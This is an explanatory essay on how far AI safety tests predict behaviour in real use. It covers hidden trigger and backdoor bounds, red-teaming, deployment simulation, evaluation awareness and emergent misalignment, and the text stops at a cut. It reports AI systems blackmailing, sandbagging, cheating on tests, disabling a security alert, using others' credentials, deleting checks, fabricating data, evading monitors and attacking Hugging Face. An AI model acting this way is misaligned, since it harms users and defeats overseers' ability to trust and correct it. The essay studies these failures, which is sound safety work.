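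Multiplying the failure rates of redundant systems gives their joint failure rate only if the systems fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, written separately to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, which suggests that inputs that are hard for one programmer tend to be hard for others. Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates, because joint failures would be as rare as the failures the tests were supposed to rule out. Similarly, an AI company that uses a second model to monitor the first can multiply the two error rates only if it has reason to believe that the monitor's misses are unrelated to the first model's errors.

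In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a long run without failures. If the failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of surviving t hours is e⁻λᵗ. If the person starts out treating all values of λ as equally plausible, then after T hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is T/(T + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only even odds of surviving the next thousand. A much stronger claim requires strong reasons to trust the system before testing starts, such as a very simple design, and the claim then depends on how good those reasons are.

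The same calculation is somewhat more favourable for language models. A model is easy to copy, and one used a billion times a day reaches three billion uses in three days. A failure rate of one in a billion per use is therefore measurable in principle. But the company would be measuring it on its customers, after release, and would have to notice every failure. The count also restarts with each new model, whereas an aircraft's control software may stay the same for years.

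### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

The calculations so far assume that tests and real use share an input distribution. Srivastava works out how wrong an evaluator can be when they do not.

Srivastava compares two models. The first is always safe, and the second behaves identically except when its input contains a trigger. The trigger appears in a fraction ε of test inputs and a much larger fraction δ of deployment inputs. He measures harm as a loss between 0 and 1, and L is how much higher the average loss is on inputs with the trigger than on inputs without it. In deployment, the second model's average loss is therefore δL higher than the first's. In one example, developers test a self-driving car on data with very little snow, and a buyer in a snowy region then uses it in snow on nearly every trip.

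A *passive* evaluator draws m tests at random from the test distribution. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ, and when that happens both models leave the same record. The evaluator must still report a single number for the loss in deployment. An estimate that is right for the safe model is off by δL for the other one, and an estimate halfway between is off by δL/2 for both. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models the expected error is at least

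(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in a million and in a fifth of real inputs, so that ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.2. Let L = 1, which means the second model always fails on a trigger and never otherwise. With 100,000 tests, (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905, so the theorem puts the expected error at no less than 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. The halfway argument gives δL/2 where the theorem has δL/4, so the expected error is really at least 0.09. The evaluator will usually see no failures in the 100,000 tests, and the rule of three then seems to put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000, even though the second model would fail on one real input in five.

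An *adaptive* evaluator can test the car in snow, because it freely chooses each test using earlier results. Srivastava's bound for this case uses a trigger with no pattern to discover. He applies a hash function, a rule that turns each input into a random-looking number, and makes the input a trigger if its number falls below ε. Every new query then has a chance ε of hitting a trigger, however cleverly the evaluator chooses it. The expected error in the worst case is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

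With the same numbers as before, this is about 0.0000002, which is negligible. Triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in real use as in the tests. So, as Srivastava says, the adaptive bound does not produce the large gap between testing and deployment. He has to assume that somebody in deployment holds a secret to get that gap against an evaluator who can choose the tests.

His construction uses a *trapdoor function*, which is easy to compute forwards but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves when applying the function to the second part gives the first. Anyone with the key can turn any first part into a trigger by computing the matching second part. An evaluator who has no key and cannot compute the function separately can only guess at triggers. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.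 It also requires a model with such a function built into it, which seems more likely to result from sabotage than from an accident of training.

The paper is a single-author preprint and contains at least one slip. Its formula for partly visible triggers should reduce to the adaptive bound in a limiting case, but gives zero instead. The passive bound is short enough to check by hand and holds up. Srivastava says that he builds worst cases and does not claim that ordinary training produces them. How much the passive bound matters in practice depends on whether real models have triggers that are much more common in use than in tests. One possible trigger is the difference between a test and real use itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from deployment data when prompted to do so.

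### Extrapolating from near misses

A model may come close to misbehaving without doing so in any test, and the rule of three ignores these near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses them by estimating each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a particular text, such as a set of dangerous instructions, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities that the model gives to the text's tokens. This can reveal a chance of one in a hundred million without running the prompt a hundred million times. However, the evaluator has to see the token probabilities, which requires more than pure black-box access.

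In a large deployment, most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a sample of prompts rises predictably as the sample grows. Roughly, its negative logarithm falls by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They extend this trend to larger samples using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a few decades of records.

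Suppose, as an invented example, that the most dangerous of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻², and the most dangerous of 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. An evaluator who had run each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures, yet could predict that a deployment a hundred times larger would contain a prompt that elicits the behaviour one time in ten.

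Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test, for behaviours that included help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions. This improves on counting failures, but it assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones and that the trend continues beyond the data. The second assumption fails if only an exact code triggers the behaviour. Prompts without the code don't make the behaviour any more likely, so even the highest probabilities in the test sample give no warning. The method can therefore improve an estimate of how often a failure occurs, but it can't guarantee that one never will.

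### Searching for failures

Red teams search for failures instead of sampling inputs representatively, so they can find in an afternoon a failure that random tests would miss for years. One such failure refutes any guarantee that covers it, but is little help in estimating how often the system fails.

Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional person who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that whenever a model found a gentler way out, such as emailing the chief executive, the team added a line to close it off. The result was still reasonable evidence that the model could blackmail someone in some situation, though very poor evidence about how often it would do so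 in ordinary use. Many people misread it, including critics who thought the added lines made it worthless. An AISI report that July complained that many studies of this kind lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and that people often exaggerated what the studies meant.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a certain serious flaw, and that the red team would find the flaw 80 per cent of the time if it were there. If the team finds nothing, either the flaw exists and the team missed it (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02), or there is no flaw (0.90). The probability that the flaw exists is now 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2 per cent.

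The result depends heavily on both of the starting numbers:

| Chance that the search finds the flaw if it exists | Remaining probability, starting from 10% | Remaining probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 16.7% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The 80 per cent is usually a guess. A developer can estimate it better by planting known flaws in a copy of the system and counting how many the red team finds, but the team might find nearly all of those and none of a kind that nobody has imagined. If a second team also finds nothing, the 2.2 per cent falls to about 0.4 per cent provided that team's misses are unrelated to the first team's, but it stays at 2.2 per cent if both teams have the same blind spots.

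A search that finds nothing in a day also deserves a lower figure in the first column than one that finds nothing in a month. Before Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available inside the company, a team spent 24 hours examining it along about a dozen lines of inquiry. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card (the report that accompanies a model), says that the team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours. The search was still useful, because it could have found something that would have stopped the release.

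Outside evaluators are about to face the same problem at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The claims it will assess include one that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to work against its developers. Better access should make a search more likely to find a flaw that exists. But even if Apollo confirms the claim, that will only mean that the searches found nothing, and the strength of that evidence depends on how good the searchers were.

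### What OpenAI's three methods can show

OpenAI's December 2026 post on measuring alignment describes three methods that give different kinds of evidence. The first is static evaluation, which uses a fixed set of tasks and criteria. OpenAI often writes one after identifying a particular type of failure, then runs it on each new model. For GPT-6.2, these evaluations covered failures such as getting round explicit prohibitions, hiding obstacles from users and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks stay the same, OpenAI can tell whether a known problem has come back, but it learns much less about problems nobody has identified yet.

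The second method is to monitor models during training and real use. This covers a much wider range of tasks, and monitors can catch failures that nobody would have thought to test for. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes a case from inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied this to monitoring notifications too and disabled a security alert. Of the three methods, monitoring comes closest to measuring a rate under real conditions. But it counts only the failures that monitors detect, and it can count a failure in real use only after it has happened.

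The third method uses AI agents as auditors that try to provoke misbehaviour. According to HeadTopics, these auditors have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, deleted checks that stood in the way, and made up substitute data without telling the user. The method does not show how often models do this in real use. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* adds that the findings depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, so the 80 per cent problem applies here too.

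OpenAI argues that the three methods together give stronger evidence than any one of them, which is plausible because each covers some of what the others miss. An auditing agent can discover a failure, a new static test can track it, and monitoring can estimate how common it is. An absence of alarms is less reassuring the more often monitors miss failures, and developers can partly measure how often that happens. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* mentions that OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them. Such tests let developers measure the detection rate instead of guessing it, at least for incidents that resemble the ones tested.

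### Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm

No trigger, however rare, can make a model do something it is unable to do. A developer who could show that a model is incapable of sabotage would therefore not have to test it in every situation that might trigger sabotage.

Evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do*. A model that completes a task has at least that much ability. If it fails, the evaluators may have used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts, and someone else may later succeed with the same model. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of research on evaluation methods, also concludes that benchmarks often fail to establish true upper bounds.

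An inability claim is still strong, though not certain, when a model fails at the easiest step of a task after skilled people have spent months trying to help it. The problem is more serious when a model scores well. The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that companies' published results on dangerous capabilities, especially biological ones, often look strong, and that the companies usually do not explain why those results indicate safety.

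Google DeepMind did give such an explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case covers *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and stealth comparable to that of the most skilled humans. It then argues from tests on stand-in tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

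*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports a review of this argument by six outside reviewers, who worked about one day a week for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and stating its structure openly, but found the main claim too loosely defined to assess. DeepMind had not said what counts as severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

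The reviewers mainly objected to the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind supported this premise by reasoning that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies. The reviewers replied with two accidents that required no stealth. In both, somebody had access to a sensitive system and the ordinary checks failed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a botched software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

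Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so only CrowdStrike is a counter-example by their definition. CrowdStrike still undermines the premise, even though both incidents were accidents and the safety case is about models that mean to do harm. If one bad change can do billions of dollars of damage by accident, someone could make the same change on purpose, and would need to escape notice only until it took effect. A model might manage that with far less stealth than DeepMind's tests looked for, so a model's failure on those tests is weaker evidence of safety than the argument needs.

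DeepMind explained the intent of its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers also wanted the safety case to include how long it remains valid and what behaviour would show that it no longer applies. Situational awareness and some of the skills that underlie stealth also make an AI product more useful, so the developer is working to strengthen abilities that must be absent for the argument to hold.

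## How well have tests forecast behaviour in real use?

Developers record what their models do after release, so they can compare forecasts with what happened. The published comparisons, which are mostly about rates, suggest that a developer who replays real conversations through a new model can predict how often a known kind of misbehaviour will occur, usually to within a factor of five. Purpose-written tests have predicted these rates less accurately, partly because models can often tell that they are being tested. Researchers have also found misbehaviour that nobody was testing for.

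### Replaying real conversations

A company about to release a model usually has an older one in use, and its users have already written a huge number of realistic prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used such prompts to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They call this method *deployment simulation*.

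They draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. For each message, they delete everything that came after it and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 about a tax form and, two exchanges later, typed "are you sure?". The unreleased model, GPT-5.4, receives the conversation up to and including that question, with GPT-5.2's answers, and writes its own reply.

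An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list. The team adds any that the audit finds, finalises the instructions for an AI grader, and counts the replies the grader flags in each category. If the grader flags 20 replies in 100,000 for lying about tool use, the forecast for that category is 20 per 100,000. After release, the team runs the same grader with the same instructions on real conversations with the new model.

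The method tests the new model on the kinds of inputs the old model's users typed, so it relies on people continuing to type roughly the same things. It also simulates only one reply at a time, which leaves out how users react to the new model, although the researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 categories, some for forbidden content and some for conduct such as deceiving the user about tools. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts come close to real predictions, because the team froze them before looking at the outcomes, though they include a software change made after GPT-5.4 came out. The team reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models after the event. The data leave out business customers, programmers using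 OpenAI's Codex tool, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 pairs of a category and a release, the forecast rates and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts can correlate this well with real rates and still be inaccurate. Suppose four kinds of misbehaviour occur 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times per 100,000 replies, and a forecaster predicts half the true rate each time. The correlation on a log scale is then 1, although every forecast is wrong by a factor of two. When rates differ this much between categories, a forecaster can achieve a high correlation just by knowing which failures are common and which are rare, and most of that is clear from the previous model's record.

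The simulation did well at the harder task of predicting the direction of change. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the true rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent). The older tests got 7 of 13 right (54 per cent), about the same as chance. All 13 cases concern forbidden content, because the older tests cover only that. Across all the tracked categories, the simulation was right 84 per cent of the time. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and even if they were independent, 12 successes would be compatible with a true accuracy of anything from about 64 per cent upwards.

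The researchers had also written down in advance that their forecasts would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. The results did not support this. The simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The score measures how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, so one very inaccurate forecast has a large effect on the average.

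| Change in the real rate when GPT-5.4 replaced its predecessor | Simulation closer than the older tests | Simulation closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 categories | 8 of 11 categories |
| By less than that | 2 of 5 categories | 3 of 9 categories |

The method therefore helps most in categories where behaviour shifts. Ideally, a developer would use it for those categories and the old rates for the others, but nobody knows before the release which categories will shift. Unlike an assumption of no change, the method can also forecast whether a rate will rise or fall.

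The simulation's worst error was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment, so the prompts came from its actual users. Any remaining difference from GPT-5.4's real record had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as software settings and tools that worked differently. These differences explained most of the largest errors. If the surroundings had been simulated perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers have since corrected what they think was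 the main cause, a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves real users.

Rates also change after a model is released. In many categories, they varied more while one model was in use than they did from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during that time. A forecast of a single rate may therefore be right one month and wrong the next.

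The method has succeeded once as a search for new problems. The researchers' audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and the researchers say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. By the usual statistics of rare failures, the simulation would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The study therefore provides evidence about failure rates but very little about guarantees.

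### Agents and outsiders

A chat reply is relatively easy to simulate because it depends mostly on the text so far. An agent is harder to simulate because it may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and databases, and these may have changed or disappeared since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live versions could cause the damage that the developer is trying to forecast.

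Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A third model then tried to pick out the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulation for the real session only 11.6 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50, after they gave the tool simulator the record of the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The simulation was therefore convincing to a model, but this does not show that it yields the right rate of rare and damaging actions. The correct way to test that is to compare the simulated sessions with what agents do after release.

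Outside evaluators do not have access to a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll had five recent models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with OpenAI's private figures.

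The old WildChat conversations were more informative than one might expect. In the parallel analysis by Williams and colleagues, forecasts based on them were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9 per cent of the time. However, Sheahan and Carroll report that 95 per cent of predictions fell only within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, than for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short, and 3 per cent of the sample consists of a single message saying hello.

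Sheahan and Carroll also had a judge model rate replies from 15 models made by four companies, and compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages elaborate scenarios to draw out serious misconduct. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This could mean that evaluators can learn something from everyday chats about how models behave when the stakes are high. A more cautious explanation is that ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, largely determine Petri's overall scores as well as the judge's. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is correct. If the cautious one is, an evaluator can learn little about rare serious acts from the agreement.

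### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they do not look like tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. If the model behaves differently as a result, the test does not measure how it behaves in real use.

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement, from 2025, of how well models distinguish tests from real use. Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The models answered "test" too often, so some of the tests they identified correctly reflected a general tendency to give that answer.

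Williams and colleagues found a much larger difference when they asked GPT-5.2 directly whether transcripts came from tests. It classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.12 per cent of simulated ones. The conventional tests often contained obvious cues, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

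A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the question unprompted, so the researchers also read the model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before its answer. In one group of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in 26.8 per cent of runs that its alignment was being tested. It wrote this in 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) uses a broader term, *metagaming*, for a model's reasoning about who might be grading or monitoring it. The term applies whether or not the model thinks it is being tested, and whether or not it is right. During one stretch of training for OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, even though this training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming accompanied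 both good and bad behaviour.

One of OpenAI's results shows why this makes a good score hard to interpret. In a test that tempts a model to falsify safety logs, o3 late in its capability training misbehaved in 95.2 per cent of runs and metagamed in 54.9 per cent. The released version misbehaved in 0.7 per cent and metagamed in 2.7 per cent. Safety training may have taught the model to be honest for the right reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which.

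Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test, which would lead testers to underestimate the rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that special training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but warned that part of the fall might be due to a growing ability to recognise tests. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

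*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a cruder experiment with a similar result. To a task designed to tempt models into cheating, peralice added an opening line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated on most of peralice's other traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

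Test awareness can also distort measurements of ability. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers possible *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous skills. Testers would then underestimate the model's abilities.

### Worse in the test than in real use

Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use, which few people expected. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which OpenAI published in November, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real situations. The test gives an agent a long task and puts a warning in its way, and the agent passes if it respects the warning. All six models passed less often in the test than in real use.

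Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) puts the gap between test and real behaviour at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The test scores considerably overstated how reckless these agents were in real use. The real cases came from anonymised Codex records. In 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, the models wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

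Hsu and Arnesen looked for the reason in what the models thought the test was about. Infobae reports that agents respected the warning 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly worked out that they were supposed to, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they decided that the test was about *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. This misunderstanding could explain the lower rate, because an agent on guard against planted text has a reason to ignore a warning it finds in a file.

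These figures alone do not establish a cause, since the scenarios that led models to guess wrongly might also have been harder. So the researchers varied what they told the agents. Saying only that they were in an evaluation did not change performance significantly, but naming the correct objective raised it substantially and naming an incorrect one lowered it substantially. This fits the results of *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, which tested a different model, Qwen3-32B, on a set of risky requests. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits.

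According to Infobae, the study's authors say that test cases were matched only approximately to real ones and that six models are too few for broad conclusions. The warnings in real programming sessions may also be clearer or easier to obey than invented ones, which would produce a gap even if no model suspected a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this kind of problem "eval-deployment mismatch". A model can mistake a test for real work and still act differently in a real job that the test failed to reproduce.

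OpenAI adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore help a developer choose between two models even though it gave the wrong rate for both. A developer could correct for the gap between test and real use if it were the same across models, but a range of 10 to 37 points among six models suggests that it is not. This evidence concerns the rates of one kind of decision.

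Such a correction is harder with newer models. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Many measurements of evaluation awareness depend on what a model writes in its chain of thought, so they may increasingly undercount it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* makes the same point about models that act on a suspicion that they are being tested without stating it.

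Anthropic looks for such unstated awareness with tools that examine a model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed those choices, in direction or size. This is a good objection, because readers cannot tell from the 43 per cent whether to adjust Anthropic's results up or down. Fable 5.2 cheated less when it read that it was in a benchmark, while OpenAI's agents ignored more warnings when they misjudged what a test was for.

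### Misbehaviour nobody was testing for

The audits look for new kinds of behaviour, but all the other methods measure behaviour that somebody has already thought of. Some of the best-known surprises came from training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that the model advised a bored user to try expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions.

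When users in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned. It seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. That model was broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen normal behaviour.

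*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect by training models, including much smaller ones, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. A leading explanation is that a model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character from the text it was first trained on, and that examples of bad conduct make a malicious character more prominent. This explanation also fits a stranger result described in *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, in which a model trained to use 19th-century names for birds also expressed 19th-century opinions about women.

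Narrow training in bad conduct may not always spread in this way. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested a similar case by training a version of Claude on the worst practice tasks they could find, many of them broken or impossible in ways that reward cheating. The resulting model, which *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* calls "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things only by telling it that it would be graded and putting a grader in plain view.

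An evaluator in 2024 who had read all of Betley's training examples would probably not have foreseen the remark about Hitler. By 2026, an evaluator who had learned from that case might have wrongly expected Hacker Opus to behave badly in all areas. These experiments show that researchers are still poor at predicting from a model's training what it will do in an untested situation outside the range of that training. They also matter for guarantees, because a single triggered failure refutes one. They provide almost no evidence about how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because nobody released these models.

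A test can also put a model in a situation that nobody has tested. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking this test and decrypted the answers.

In a far more serious incident in July, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main aim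 was to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

The incident refutes any guarantee that such agents would stay within their authorised task. It does not provide a usable failure rate, because it was a single event in which many agents influenced each other, so the 700 participants cannot be counted as independent failures. Tests that examine one agent at a time also cannot show what an agent does when hundreds of others are already taking part in an attack, because they include no messages from other agents.

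Developers can turn an incident into a test. Anthropic put Hacker Opus into a replica of the conditions that preceded the Hugging Face attack, and it hacked there as well. OpenAI built evaluations from the failures of a different model, the long-task model whose internal use it had paused. It reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use, but gives no figures for the improvement.

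## Does knowing what a system wants tell us what it will do?

We often use what people want and believe to predict how they will act in situations we have never seen them in. If a colleague wants a promotion and believes the boss hates lateness, we expect the colleague to be early for an important meeting, even if it is their first. An evaluator who knew an AI system's goals and beliefs might predict its behaviour in untested situations in the same way. This method can rule out many acts, but it seldom leaves only one, and the prediction can be badly wrong if the evaluator is mistaken about the goals or beliefs.

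### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this method the *intentional stance*. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares it with two other ways of predicting. In the *physical stance*, we predict from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, we assume a thing will do what its makers designed it to do. Almost anyone can use the design stance to tell when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but that assumption fails if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium.

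In the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict everything from physics, competing with an Earthling. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts at once that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating the whole journey, including every time the car brakes.

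The Earthling's prediction leaves out the route and the kind of wine. Dennett thinks such gaps are typical. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so the intentional stance lets us narrow the options but not predict the exact move. We can't use it to predict exactly which shares a trader will buy, though we may be able to predict confidently that the trader won't buy utilities today.

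The method is attractive for language models because predicting a reply from the physical stance means doing the model's calculations, and the design stance is unreliable when nobody wrote the behaviour by hand. But Dennett's rules work best for familiar creatures. He tells us to start with the desires an agent ought to have, which for people include survival, comfort and food, but there is no agreed list for a language model. The rules also give no clear answer when an agent is irrational, such as when it seems to hold contradictory beliefs. Dennett thinks there may then be no fact about exactly what it believes.

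### Two world models behind the same behaviour

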